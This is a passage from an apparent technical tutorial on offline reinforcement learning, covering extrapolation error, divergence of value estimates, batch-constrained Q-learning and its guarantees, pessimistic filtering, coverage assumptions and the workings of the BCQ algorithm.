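They then ran tests that removed more of Q-learning. They trained an agent normally for a while, then split it into two identical copies. One copy stopped learning but kept playing, and the other trained on the data this produced. Although the second copy started with a good policy and data from that same policy, its performance dropped rapidly in all but the easiest games.

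The drop persisted when SARSA replaced Q-learning, even though SARSA takes the next action from the data instead of choosing the one with the highest value. It also persisted with plain regression on the returns the agent had obtained, which involves no bootstrapping. In both cases the network learned accurate values for the usual actions but made large errors on unusual ones. Some of these errors were overestimates, so a policy that picked the action with the highest estimated value chose the wrong one.

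### What the tandem results change in the four-step account

The four steps in this account are an uncorrected error, the choice of the highest estimate, bootstrapping, and the absence of new data. The tandem results suggest that a policy can fail even if training doesn't involve choosing the highest estimate or bootstrapping from it. If the network is wrong about a rare action, the final policy can be bad simply because it compares that action with the others. The two steps explain only how the error gets into the values of recorded actions and how it can become enormous.

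The failure persisted when Ostrovski and colleagues removed bootstrapping. For Atari games and value networks like theirs, this is strong evidence that bootstrapping amplifies the failure rather than causing it. Amplification can still do great harm, and in the HalfCheetah runs it may have turned a policy with some bad choices into one with a negative return. Nobody seems to have run the same substitutions on those robots, so it is still unclear how much bootstrapping contributed to the failure there.

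These experiments make the absence of new data look more important. The passive agent's performance improved substantially when as little as 10 to 20% of its training data came from its own play, and 50% closed the gap completely. The agent's own data include the actions it overrates and their outcomes.

The passive agent's performance also came closer to the active agent's when the active agent took random actions more often. Having the game sometimes repeat the previous action made no real difference, presumably because this kind of randomness adds no new choices to the data. Performance fell both with a buffer holding data from several stages of training and with a stream of data from one frozen policy, but it fell more slowly with the buffer.

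The network's shape also affected the gap between the active and passive agents. On simple control tasks such as balancing a pole, wider networks had a smaller gap and deeper networks a larger one. On Atari, Ostrovski and colleagues let the passive agent share some of the active agent's layers and train only the rest. The passive agent did better the more layers it shared, and it matched the active agent when it had only the final layer left to train. This fits their view that the harm comes from how a network generalises to rare actions. Extra training didn't help, and more updates per step made the passive agent worse.

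Agarwal and colleagues had more success with the same family of algorithms, probably because their data was larger and more varied. The tandem agents drew on the latest million transitions, while Agarwal's had 50 million from a whole training history. When Ostrovski and colleagues enlarged the passive agent's buffer, its decline slowed, but it still ended well below the active agent. The Adam optimiser, which had greatly helped offline DQN, improved both tandem agents but left the gap between them unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues also reported results from the best point in training, before any later decline, so part of the disagreement may come from when each group measured performance.

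### Predicting runaway values

Some overestimation levels off and some grows without limit. Yue and colleagues developed a way to tell early in training which will happen. They calculate how much an update aimed at one input changes the network's value at another, and write this as G. Take one recorded state-action pair x, and let x* be the next state together with the action the policy prefers there. The quantity to watch is

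λ = γG(x*,x) − G(x,x).

G(x,x) measures how far an update moves the value of the recorded pair, and γG(x*,x) measures how far it moves the target. A positive λ means the target moves further than the estimate, which is the condition for self-excitation.

We can check this on the one-state example, with G(x,x) = 1. If the network's value for the unrecorded action is always 5 above its value for the recorded one, both values rise by the same amount, so G(x*,x) is also 1 and λ = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. The recorded action's value therefore settles at 595, as before. If the network's value for the unrecorded action is always 2% higher, λ = 0.99 × 1.02 − 1 = 0.0098, and the value grows without limit.

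A real batch has many pairs that affect one another. Yue and colleagues put the same differences into a matrix and take its largest eigenvalue, which is the fastest rate at which any pattern of errors in the batch can grow. They call this the self-excite eigenvalue measure (SEEM). When they varied the discount factor in tests on simulated robots, a positive SEEM coincided with runs in which the values eventually passed a million.

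The theory also predicts how the values will grow. For a two-layer network trained with the simplest method, the inverse of the value should fall linearly and reach zero at a definite step. Yue and colleagues fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 of one run and predicted that the network would break down at step 605. At that step, its outputs stopped being valid numbers. For a three-layer network trained with the Adam optimiser, the values should grow as the cube of the number of steps, and Yue and colleagues observed this growth in their runs.

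A lower discount factor makes runaway growth less likely. With γ = 0.9, the estimate in the 2% case settles at 1/(1 − 0.918), or about 12.2, compared with a correct value of 10. But a lower discount factor also gives less weight to later outcomes, such as a patient's survival in the diuretic study.

The predictions apply under restrictive conditions. The analysis omits policy constraints and the slowly moving target networks that most algorithms use, and it assumes that the policy has settled on its preferred actions. Yue and colleagues observed this settling in their experiments but can't yet explain it. SEEM also doesn't detect values that are stable but wrong.

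### Scarce data and layer normalisation

Value estimates diverged far more often when batches were small. Yue and colleagues took standard datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and a two-legged walker and kept a random 50%, 10% or 1% of the transitions. At 10%, performance fell sharply for all the offline algorithms they tried. At 1%, the algorithms scored between about 50 and 150 points in total over nine tasks, on a scale where an expert scores about 100 on each. Value estimates diverged in every algorithm, including those that keep the policy close to the data.

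Sampling transitions individually causes part of the problem. In a complete record, the next state of one transition is the starting state of another, so the batch contains an action there and training corrects that action's value. If only a random 1% of transitions are kept, the one that follows a given transition is missing 99% of the time. Most targets then depend on states for which the batch may contain no action. Real records can have such gaps too. Yue and colleagues mention that complete patient histories are often unavailable in health care.

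Layer normalisation, the rescaling step that Yue and colleagues add to the network, helped most when data was scarce. With 1% of the data, it raised the total score of CQL, an algorithm that deliberately lowers the values of unfamiliar actions, from 50 to 300. It raised the score of TD3+BC, which adds an imitation term to TD3, from 70 to 228. With the full data, it made little difference. In a separate comparison, two other common techniques, weight decay and dropout, did not stop the divergence.

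Yue and colleagues also tested whether staying close to the data is enough alone. They trained Diffusion-QL, which has an adjustable penalty for departing from the recorded actions, on a maze task. A simulated four-legged robot earns a reward only at the goal, and most of the recorded routes are poor. With a weak penalty, the policy did fairly well at first, but then its value estimates diverged and its score fell to zero. With a strong penalty, the value estimates stayed under control, but the policy copied the poor routes and never got out of the maze. Adding layer normalisation to the weak-penalty version kept both its value estimates and its performance stable.

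In a rerun by Yue and colleagues, plain Diffusion-QL averaged 29.6 over six such mazes at the end of training, and the version with layer normalisation averaged 80.8. In the original developers' runs, the best scores Diffusion-QL reached at any time during training averaged 75.4. On one medium-sized maze, the best score was 79.8 and the final score was 0.0. Training had produced a good policy at some point, but someone with only the batch would have had no sure way of knowing when to stop.

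In 2026 Zhang and colleagues still treated overestimation of out-of-distribution actions as a central problem of offline learning. They steered the learner towards actions on which two Q-networks agree, which helps only where the networks don't make the same error.

The table lists the conditions that these experiments connect with more or less danger.

| Condition | Effect on the danger | Main evidence |
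|---|---|---|
| Data from an expert or from one fixed policy | Raises it; DDPG, SAC and TD3 all failed | Fujimoto and colleagues; Kumar and colleagues |
| More data from the same expert | Little or no change | Kumar |
| Random or exploratory data | Lowers it, if the data also reach useful states | Kumar and colleagues; *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* |
| Tens of millions of transitions from many policies | Lowers it; QR-DQN and REM beat the best recorded policy on most games | Agarwal and colleagues |
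| A very small sample of a large record | Raises it, even for algorithms that stay close to the data | Agarwal and colleagues; Yue and colleagues |
| Some data from the learner's own actions | Lowers it; a share of 50% closed the gap | Ostrovski and colleagues |
| Longer training on the same data | Can raise it after early success | Ostrovski and colleagues; Yue and colleagues |
| A discount factor close to 1 | Raises the risk of runaway values | Yue and colleagues |
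| The lower of two Q-values in the target (TD3) | Helps with varied data, not enough with narrow data | Agarwal and colleagues; Kumar and colleagues |
| Layer normalisation | Limits runaway values, but can't supply missing outcomes | Yue and colleagues |
| Wrong actions with no lasting consequences, as in Pong | Lowers the harm from a false value | Ostrovski and colleagues |

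## Restricting actions to the data: the exact rule and its guarantees

The simplest remedy for false values of unrecorded actions is to exclude those actions from both the training targets and the final choice of action. Fujimoto and colleagues made this an exact rule for problems with finitely many states and actions, and proved guarantees for it. The strongest guarantees require that taking the same action in the same state always has the same outcome.

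### The decision problem implied by the batch

A learner that only resamples a fixed batch can learn nothing about the environment beyond the frequencies in the batch. To describe what it does learn, Fujimoto and colleagues define a second decision problem, which we can call the batch problem. It has the same states and actions as the true one, but its transition probabilities are the recorded frequencies:

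p̂(s′|s,a) = N(s,a,s′) / N(s,a)

Here N(s,a) is the number of times the batch contains action a in state s, and N(s,a,s′) is the number of those times that the next state was s′. Suppose physicians gave a drug to ten patients in the same state, and the next morning seven were in state A and three in state B. In the batch problem, the drug leads to A with probability 0.7 and to B with probability 0.3, whatever the true probabilities are.

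An action with no records in a state has no transition frequencies, so the batch problem needs some other outcome for it. Fujimoto and colleagues have the unrecorded action end the task and give a reward equal to the value the table held for that state and action before training.

Q-learning on the batch converges to the optimal values of the batch problem (Theorem 1). The step size α has to shrink over time, but slowly enough that the steps add up to infinity, as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on do. This explains the earlier example of a table that started at 100. The drug that nobody gave has an immediate reward of 100 in the batch problem, so the value Q-learning finds for it is correct for that problem but not for the real one.

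### The recursive formula for extrapolation error

Take a policy π that picks one action π(s) in each state. Let Q(s,a) be its true value and Q̂(s,a) its value in the batch problem. The extrapolation error is ε(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Q̂(s,a), so a negative error means that the batch gives too high a value. It satisfies

ε(s,a) = Σ [p(s′|s,a) − p̂(s′|s,a)] × [r + γQ̂(s′,π(s′))] + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) ε(s′,π(s′)),

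where p is the true transition probability and both sums run over the possible next states s′.

The first sum is the error that arises at this step. For each next state, it multiplies the gap between the true and recorded probabilities by the value of reaching that state in the batch problem. If that value is the same for every next state, wrong probabilities add no error here. The second sum is the discounted error at the next step, averaged over the true probabilities, and it includes the errors from later steps in the same way.

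State-action pairs that the policy never reaches do not appear in the formula, so the error depends on the policy as well as the batch.

### Batch-constrained policies and the constrained update

A policy is *batch-constrained* if, in every state it reaches, it takes only actions that the batch contains for that state. A batch is *coherent* if every next state in it is also the starting state of a recorded transition, unless the task ends there. A batch of complete episodes is always coherent.

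Theorem 2 covers deterministic problems, in which an action taken in a given state always has the same result. It states that a policy has zero extrapolation error for all reward functions exactly when it is batch-constrained. A single record of an action shows its only possible next state, so p̂ equals p and the first sum in the formula is zero. The error at each pair is then γ times the error at the next pair. If the policy never leaves the recorded pairs, these repeated factors of γ shrink the error to zero.

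Conversely, suppose the policy reaches an unrecorded pair. The batch problem sends it to the invented exit, while the real environment sends it somewhere else. The two values might agree by chance for one reward function, so the theorem is stated for all reward functions.

The theorem also guarantees that a coherent batch allows at least one batch-constrained policy if the task starts in a recorded state. Each recorded action leads to another recorded state, which has its own recorded action, and so on until the task ends.

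To find the best such policy, Fujimoto and colleagues change one thing in the Q-learning update:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′)], where the maximum runs only over actions a′ recorded in s′.

This method is called batch-constrained Q-learning, or BCQL. (BCQ is the later version with neural networks.) In the first diuretic example, the next morning's values were 90 for giving the drug and 84 for withholding it, and the target was 89.1. If the batch had no case of giving the drug in that state, BCQL would use 0.99 × 84 = 83.16 instead. In the one-state example, BCQL would take the maximum over the recorded action alone, and that action's value would settle at the correct 100 instead of 595. The final policy also chooses only among the actions recorded in each state, taking the one with the highest Q-value.

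Theorem 3 shows that the restriction does not stop BCQL from learning the optimal values when data are unlimited. If the learner keeps sampling every possible transition, the rule excludes no action, and BCQL converges to those values just as Q-learning does.

Theorem 4 covers the case of interest, a limited batch. It shows that BCQL converges to the best batch-constrained policy when the problem is deterministic and the batch is coherent. The earlier results establish that Q-learning solves the batch problem and that this problem is identical to the true one on recorded pairs. Because the rule excludes unrecorded actions, the best policy left in the batch problem is also the best that recorded actions allow in the true problem.

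This policy can earn a higher return than any recorded episode, because it can join parts of different episodes. Suppose one recorded episode earns 5 on the way to a state m and nothing afterwards, while another earns nothing on the way to m and 10 afterwards. With γ = 0.99, their returns are 5 and 9.9. BCQL follows the first episode to m and the second from there, for a return of 14.9.

The theorem guarantees that BCQL's return from any state in the batch is at least as high as that of every recorded continuation from that state. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that BCQL is also guaranteed to match or outperform the behaviour policy from any such state. This is true if the batch includes every action the behaviour policy might take along the way, but it can fail otherwise, because a behaviour policy that chooses at random may not be batch-constrained itself. For example, suppose a behaviour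 policy presses one of two buttons at random, where the first gives a reward of 100 and the second gives nothing, and the batch contains a single episode in which it pressed the second. The behaviour policy's average return is 50, but BCQL can only press the second button and gets nothing.

### Chance outcomes

When outcomes are random, the restriction does not remove model bias, and the resulting error can be large. Suppose an action appears in the batch once, with a reward of +10, but its reward is actually +10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise. Its expected value is then 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8. Because the action is in the batch, the restriction allows it, and its estimated value is +10. The error formula gives (0.1 − 1) × 10 + (0.9 − 0) × (−10) = −18, which is the full difference between the true value and the estimate.

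If the batch also contains a second action that always gives a reward of 5, and the behaviour policy chose it 99% of the time, that policy's average reward is 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 8 = 4.87. BCQL estimates the value of the bad action at 10 and the second action at 5, so it takes the bad action every time and gets an average reward of −8. The guarantee of matching the behaviour policy no longer holds, even though every action the learned policy takes is in the batch.

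Such luck is common when a batch has many rare actions. If 20 actions of this kind each appear once, the chance that at least one of them paid +10 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and taking the maximum then selects an action that did. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) similarly warns that policies restricted to the behaviour policy's range of actions can become unsafe with even a few noisy actions or rewards.

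More records of the same action quickly reduce the chance that the bad action's average exceeds 5, from 10% with one record to 1% with two and 0.1% with three. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that an exact match between p̂ and p may still take infinitely many records.

Chance can also lead the policy to a state outside the batch. If a drug causes a severe reaction once in a thousand cases, a batch of 100 cases has a 90% chance of containing no reaction. Every possible check of the records could show that the batch is coherent and the policy is batch-constrained, but the drug will eventually lead to a state with no recorded action, where the rule permits nothing.

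Information missing from the state, such as frailty that a physician sees but the record omits, has a similar effect, and more data may not fix it. The recorded frequencies will stabilize as the records grow, but they will describe frail patients for one action and sturdier patients for the other.

### Gaps in the record and states that never recur

Coherence fails if the batch is a random sample of single transitions, like the 1% samples that Yue and colleagues used, or if a log stops partway through an episode. Some next states then have no recorded action, so the constrained update has no actions to maximize over. Someone has to supply a value for those states, which brings back the problem of the invented exit.

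The rule has a more serious problem when states are continuous measurements, because hardly any state occurs twice. Nearly every state in the batch then has exactly one recorded action, so the maximum in the update has only one candidate. BCQL just computes the return of each recorded episode, without choosing between actions or combining parts of different episodes. Almost every state the policy meets after training will be new, and a new state has no recorded actions for the policy to choose from.

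Continuous actions add to this problem. Even if a state recurred, an insulin rate of 1.30 units per hour would count as unrecorded if the batch had only 1.31 for that state.

One solution is to group similar states, as Lee and colleagues did when they sorted patient-days into 60 types. The rule then applies again, but each type contains patients who differ, so the same action can lead to different results even if each patient's response is fixed. Grouping therefore loses the determinism that Theorems 2 and 4 assume. The other solution, used by BCQ, is to allow actions similar to what is recorded, using a learned model of the behaviour policy's actions.

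### Common actions in rarely visited states

For a batch-constrained policy, Fujimoto and colleagues put staying close to recorded actions first and reaching familiar states second. When outcomes are deterministic, meeting the first goal also meets the second, because a recorded action always leads to a recorded state. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) shows that when outcomes are random, a rule that restricts only actions can fail even in very small problems.

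They tested finite versions of several offline algorithms on two such problems, with 100 runs at each sample size, and counted how often each algorithm found the optimal policy. One problem is a ten-step "combination lock" with two actions. They gave BCQL a threshold so it could ignore actions that made up only a small share of the choices in a state. It still performed badly because it used values from states that rarely appeared in the data.

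An invented example with the same weakness shows how this happens. The agent first chooses between leaving, which gives a reward of 5 and ends the task, and entering, which leads to nine left-or-right choices, giving 512 possible routes. Each route ends with a reward of +10 one time in ten and −10 otherwise, like the lucky action above. The behaviour policy picks either option with equal probability at every choice, and the batch holds 1,000 episodes.

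About 500 of these episodes enter, so each route has about one record. Roughly 190 routes will have exactly one, and about 19 of those will show +10. BCQL finds such a route and passes its value back to the start, where entering looks worth 10 × 0.99⁹ = 9.1. This is more than 5, so the learned policy enters and follows that route, whose true value is −7.3. A threshold on each action's share does not help, because the state at the end of the route is rare but each action makes up about half of the choices in its state, at least before the records become sparse.

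Liu and colleagues therefore apply the threshold to the pair. They estimate how large a share of the batch each state-action pair makes up, μ̂(s,a), and define a filter ζ(s,a) that is 1 if this share is at least b and 0 otherwise. The target becomes

r + γ max ζ(s′,a′) Q(s′,a′),

so a pair with too few records counts as worth 0. In the invented example, a minimum of ten records removes the pairs from about the sixth choice onwards. The lucky endings no longer enter any target, and leaving has the highest value.

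Liu and colleagues use 0 as the worst case because they assume that no value is negative. In the diuretic study, where a death scores −100, a value of 0 would make an untried treatment look better than a recorded one worth −20. The replacement value would have to be −100, the lowest possible.

The second test problem, a two-step task with a rare transition, shows a weakness in SPIBB, a method that follows the behaviour policy wherever records are few. If SPIBB has to estimate that policy from the same records, the estimate is unreliable in the very cases where SPIBB depends on it. SPIBB's success rate at first fell as the batch grew, because rare events began to appear in the data, and recovered only with very large batches.

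### What the filter guarantees and what it costs

For the filtered method, Liu and colleagues prove a bound relative to any policy that seldom leaves the well-recorded pairs. If an optimal policy is among these, and the value functions can represent the result of every filtered update, the learned policy falls short of the optimal return by at most a constant times

[C√(L/n) + Cm + q] × V/(1 − γ)³.

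Here, n is the number of transitions, and V is the highest possible value. L grows slowly with the number of candidate value functions and policies, m is the error in the estimated shares, and q is the probability that the optimal policy reaches poorly recorded pairs. C is inversely proportional to the threshold b, so a higher threshold makes C smaller but leaves fewer policies to compare against.

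Unlike Theorem 4, this bound allows for random outcomes and for value functions that generalise across states. It shows what the error depends on, but it is too loose to certify a policy. With γ = 0.99, the last factor is a million times V. Even if C and L were both 1 and the other errors were 0, reducing the bound to 1% of V would take about 10¹⁶ transitions. The proof also treats the transitions as independent draws, but in a real episode each transition depends on the one before it.

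The filter can also discard good evidence. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* objects that this kind of pessimism penalises an action for leading to rarely visited states, even if the action has many records. Suppose we reverse the odds in the invented example, so that each route gives a reward of +10 nine times in ten. Following any route is now worth 7.3, and 500 recorded episodes show that entering earns a high return on average. But each ending still has only about one record, so the filter removes it and the learned policy leaves for a reward of 5. The behaviour policy, which enters half the time, earns about 6.2. Liu and colleagues' bound permits this outcome because the behaviour policy often visits pairs that the filter excludes.

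The choice of the threshold b therefore matters a good deal. In pole-balancing tests, Liu and colleagues found that larger thresholds generally worked better when the data was less random. They suggest using the largest threshold that still keeps a significant part of the states and actions.

*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) added a state filter to BCQ and trained it on 100,000 noisy transitions from Hopper. The filter ignored the values of roughly the least familiar 2% of next states. Plain BCQ learned a good policy and then lost it with further training, while the filtered version kept its gains. The test used one robot and five random seeds, and the paper's published NeurIPS reviews raise doubts about the comparison. One reviewer noted that plain BCQ scored around 1,000 here, against about 2,500 on the comparable task in the original BCQ experiments.

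Another reviewer asked why the state filter should help on Hopper. If the batch consists of whole episodes and no state ever recurs, each next state is as rare as the state before it, and a filter on pairs reduces to a filter on actions. This objection doesn't apply to the finite examples, where thousands of episodes share the early states and then spread out. It is partly valid for continuous states, where the filter can work only if the model of the data reasonably captures which states are close.

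### How much coverage is enough

Earlier theory usually assumed that the data covered everything any policy might do. The standard measure of coverage, *concentrability*, is the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. In the invented example, the ratio is 2 for a policy that always leaves, because the behaviour policy leaves half the time, and 1,024 for a policy that follows one particular route. A guarantee for every policy must use the larger number, even if the best policy is to leave.

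*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that pessimistic methods, which assign low values where data are scarce, need good coverage only of the policy they are compared with. Jamieson gives the reason in a lecture. When a learner trusts its estimates, how far it can fall short of the optimal policy depends on uncertainty about both that policy and the one it chooses, which may look good only because the data on it are poor. With pessimism, only uncertainty about the optimal policy matters.

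*Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) calls coverage of one optimal policy arguably the weakest assumption that allows accurate learning of the optimal value. For finite problems, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the number of samples that suffices as proportional to

S × H² × C* / e²,

where S is the number of states, H the number of steps, C* the concentrability of the optimal policy and e the shortfall one will accept. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many samples. If the optimal policy needs a pair that the behaviour policy never visits, C* is infinite and no amount of data is enough to find it, although the learner may still improve on the behaviour policy using the pairs it has.

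When a function has to generalise across states, data that cover a good policy don't guarantee that the learned policy will be good. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Additional Covering Distributions* (2023) gives an example in which the data cover an optimal policy and the learned policy takes an action with the highest true value in every covered state, but its return is 0. This can happen if two actions are equally good and one leads to states outside the data, where the policy has nothing to learn from. Limiting the policy to recorded actions would prevent this if the action that leads outside the data had never been recorded.

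The guarantees for large problems also depend on which value functions the network can represent. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Linear-Programming with Error-Bound Induced Constraints* (2022), Liu and colleagues' result and several later ones all assume *completeness* or something stronger. Completeness means that applying the update to any function the network can represent produces another function it can represent. This is much more demanding than being able to represent the correct Q-values. Enlarging the network does not ensure completeness, because a larger network can represent more functions and must also be able to represent their updates.

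Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q⋆-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that, in general, a learner can't succeed with a reasonable amount of partial data even if its functions include the optimal Q-values and satisfy completeness. *A Tutorial* (2025) presents a positive result for one covered policy, also under completeness but with an extra assumption about rewards. The results seem to differ because of which values the functions must represent. Methods that repeatedly evaluate and improve a policy need accurate values for every policy they produce, and a function class chosen only to fit the optimal values may not provide them.

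## How BCQ applies the restriction with neural networks

Continuous states rarely recur, so BCQ can't look up the actions recorded in each state. Instead, it uses a neural network to generate actions like those recorded in similar states. It then uses Q-values to choose among a few of these candidates, both in the training target and when the policy acts.

Fujimoto and colleagues define an action's similarity to the batch as how likely the action is in a given state, based on the recorded decisions. A policy could then take only likely actions. These likelihoods are hard to estimate when an action consists of several continuous numbers, but training a model to generate likely actions is easier. BCQ therefore samples actions from such a model instead of computing likelihoods.

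The algorithm trains a behaviour model, a perturbation network and two Q-networks at the same time, all from random weights. The behaviour model's first candidate actions may therefore look nothing like the recorded ones.

### The behaviour model

Ordinary behaviour cloning outputs one action per state, which fails when the record contains different actions for the same state. Suppose drivers approaching an obstacle steered left (−0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1) half the time and right (0.8) the other half. A network trained to minimise the squared error outputs the average, 0, which steers the car straight into the obstacle. BCQ needs a model that can produce either −0.8 or 0.8 in the same state.

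It uses a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE), which is a pair of networks called the *encoder* and the *decoder*. In training, the encoder receives a state and the action recorded there. It outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of J numbers, and the algorithm draws a random value for each one:

z = μ + σε,

where ε comes from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Together, the J values form the *latent vector*. The decoder receives the state and the latent vector and outputs an action. It doesn't receive the recorded action, so it can reproduce that action only if the latent vector carries the missing information, such as whether the driver went left or right. Fujimoto and colleagues set J to twice the number of components in an action, which gives 12 for HalfCheetah's six motors.

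Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = (decoded action − recorded action)² + KL/(2J)

The squared difference is the reconstruction error. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal one:

KL = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²),

where the sum runs over the J numbers. It is 0 when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1, but the latent vector is then pure noise and carries no information about the action.

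The KL term matters when the model generates actions in a new state. There is no recorded action to encode, so the algorithm draws the latent vector from a standard normal distribution and gives it to the decoder along with the state. Without the KL term, the encoder could scatter the recorded actions widely across the latent space, and a random draw would probably land somewhere the decoder had never been trained. The reconstruction error is also needed, because if training minimised only the KL term, the latent vector would carry no information and the decoder could do no better than the average action.

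In the driving example, encoding the driver's choice lowers the total loss. Steering is a single number, so J is 2. Suppose the encoder uses one of its two numbers for the choice, with μ = −1 for left, μ = 1 for right and σ = 0.5, and leaves the other as noise. KL is then about 0.82, which adds 0.2 to the loss, but the reconstruction error can fall from 0.64, the error of always driving straight, to less than 0.1.

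### Clipping the latent vector

When BCQ generates an action, it clips each number in the latent vector to between −0.5 and 0.5. Fujimoto and colleagues do this to limit generalisation beyond the actions in the data. Zhou, Bajracharya and Held (2020) explain in *PLAS* why such a limit should help. The decoder learns to turn standard normal latent vectors into recorded actions, so latent vectors that are likely under that distribution should, on average, decode to actions that are likely under the behaviour policy. Values far from 0 are unlikely, so the decoder has had little training on them.

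A range of ±0.5 is narrow. A standard normal number falls inside it only 38% of the time, and BCQ moves the other 62% to exactly −0.5 or 0.5. Suppose that recorded braking forces vary around a typical value, and that the decoder outputs 0.4z as the difference from that value. Without clipping, 95% of the generated actions would lie within about 0.8 of the typical value. With clipping, all of them lie within 0.2. The behaviour model then leaves out many actions that the batch contains, including some that may be good. (Zhou and colleagues' own method searches the latent range directly, and they allow it ±2 by default.)

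Clipping also can't guarantee that every candidate resembles a recorded action. A decoder is a continuous function, so if some latent vectors decode to a left turn and others to a right turn, those in between must decode to steering commands between the two. With the encoder in the driving example, the decoder with the lowest reconstruction error outputs 0.8 × tanh(4z), where tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. About 11% of random draws then give a steering command between −0.4 and 0.4, which no driver used. These draws all have z close to 0, so clipping doesn't remove them.

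Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020) explain in *EMaQ* that, over a whole dataset, the latent vectors a VAE's encoder produces usually don't match the standard normal distribution well, so sampling from that distribution may not reproduce the data accurately. In the driving example, the encoded vectors cluster around −1 and 1, while BCQ draws its samples from the gap between them. *Reasoning with Latent Diffusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a different generative model because of this same difficulty with mixed behaviour.

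### Ten candidate actions

For each next state s′ in the training sample, BCQ draws ten latent vectors and decodes each into a candidate action. With 100 transitions in the sample, the networks process 1,000 candidates at every training step.

BCQ draws its candidate actions from the behaviour model, so an action that makes up 1% of the model's output appears in about 10% of sets of ten candidates and 63% of sets of 100. These odds are the same whether the rare action is an excellent decision that few people made or a mistake by the behaviour model. Ghasemipour and colleagues warn that a very large number of candidates raises the chance of including an out-of-distribution action with an inaccurate value estimate. BCQ picks the candidate with the highest score, so it is likely to choose that action if the estimate is too high.

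In the driving example, 11% of the draws decode to a command that no driver used, so a set of ten candidates will include at least one such command about two thirds of the time. Whether BCQ picks it depends on the Q-values, which were learned without any data on driving straight ahead in that state.

### The perturbation network

Ten samples can easily miss the best action in a continuous range, even if they fall close to it. The perturbation network adjusts each candidate a by a small amount:

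a + ξ(s,a), with every component of ξ between −Φ and Φ.

Fujimoto and colleagues enforce this limit by passing the network's output through tanh and multiplying it by Φ. They introduced the network to reach a wider variety of actions without drawing a prohibitive number of samples.

The original paper doesn't print a default for Φ, but Liu and colleagues report that its results used 0.05. The open-source libraries d3rlpy and DI-engine also default to 0.05 (the latter in *Source code for ding.model.template.bcq*). If actions range from −1 to 1, a candidate of 0.30 can move anywhere from 0.25 to 0.35, so each component can vary over only 5% of its range. DI-engine clips any result that falls outside the permitted range. With six motors, the region around one candidate covers 0.05⁶ of all possible actions, or less than two parts in a hundred million.

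To train the network, BCQ takes a state s from the batch and generates one action for it. It then changes the network's weights φ to raise the value that the first Q-network, Q₁, gives to the adjusted action:

φ ← argmax Σ Q₁(s, a + ξ(s,a)), where a comes from the behaviour model.

In practice, each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction that increases this sum. DDPG trains its actor the same way, but that actor can output any permitted action, while the perturbation network can only move an existing candidate by up to Φ.

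The network moves actions towards higher Q-values, even when those values are wrong. Suppose Q₁ wrongly rises by 20 for each unit of movement in some direction. Moving in that direction can add up to 1 to the estimated value when Φ = 0.05, and up to 10 when Φ = 0.5. Even the smaller error can build up through bootstrapping, as in the one-state example.

The best setting depends on the data. *NeoRL* (2021) tries values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) reports that turning the network on greatly reduced performance with human data.

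### Scoring the candidates

Two Q-networks with different starting weights score each adjusted candidate. BCQ combines the scores with a weight λ on the lower one:

score = λ × lower + (1 − λ) × higher, with λ = 0.75.

With λ = 0.75, the score equals the average of the two values minus a quarter of the difference between them, so disagreement between the networks lowers the candidate's score.

Suppose that there are three candidates, A, B and C, in some next state:

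| Candidate | Scores from the two networks | Average | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 9 | 9.5 | 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 10 = 9.25 |
| B | 14 and 6 | 10 | 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 14 = 8.0 |
| C | 8.5 and 8.4 | 8.45 | 0.75 × 8.4 + 0.25 × 8.5 = 8.425 |

B has the highest average, but the networks disagree about it by 8 points, which costs it 2. A therefore has the highest weighted score. If the recorded transition had a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the training target is

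1 + 0.99 × 9.25 = 10.16.

With the plain average, the target would have used B and been 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. With only the network that scores B at 14, it would have been 14.86. In this example, the target uses A for any λ above about 0.57. Setting λ = 1 uses only the lower score, as TD3 does.

Both Q-networks train towards the same target, so their estimates tend to get closer for recorded state-action pairs. No update directly does this for unrecorded pairs, so a large gap between the estimates is a rough sign that data are scarce. Fujimoto and colleagues also want the penalty to apply to unfamiliar states. If the estimates differ for every candidate action in a next state, the target falls, and so does the estimated value of the action that led there.

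Like double Q-learning, this only helps when the networks make different errors. If both scored B at 14, BCQ would choose B unless the behaviour model hadn't proposed it.

### A complete training step

Each training step uses a fresh random sample of 100 transitions and runs in this order:

1. Update the encoder and decoder to reproduce the recorded actions.
2. Generate ten candidate actions for each next state and adjust them with the perturbation network.
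3. Score the candidates with both Q-networks, take the highest weighted score, and compute the target.
4. Move both Q-networks' values for the recorded action towards the target.
5. Update the perturbation network to raise Q₁.
6. Move the target networks 0.5% of the way towards the current ones.

BCQ keeps target networks, the slowly moving copies described earlier, for the perturbation network and the two Q-networks. Steps 2 and 3 use these copies. If a network stopped changing, its copy would close half the gap between them in about 140 training steps. The behaviour model doesn't need a copy because its training targets are the recorded actions, which don't change during training.

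When an episode ends, the target is usually just the reward, but Fujimoto and colleagues make an exception for simulations that stop at a time limit. The robot could have continued from there, so the target still includes the value of the next state.

### Choosing an action at run time

When the policy acts, it again generates ten candidates for the current state and adjusts each one. It then takes the candidate with the highest value according to Q₁ alone. Since the candidates are random, the policy may act differently on two visits to the same state.

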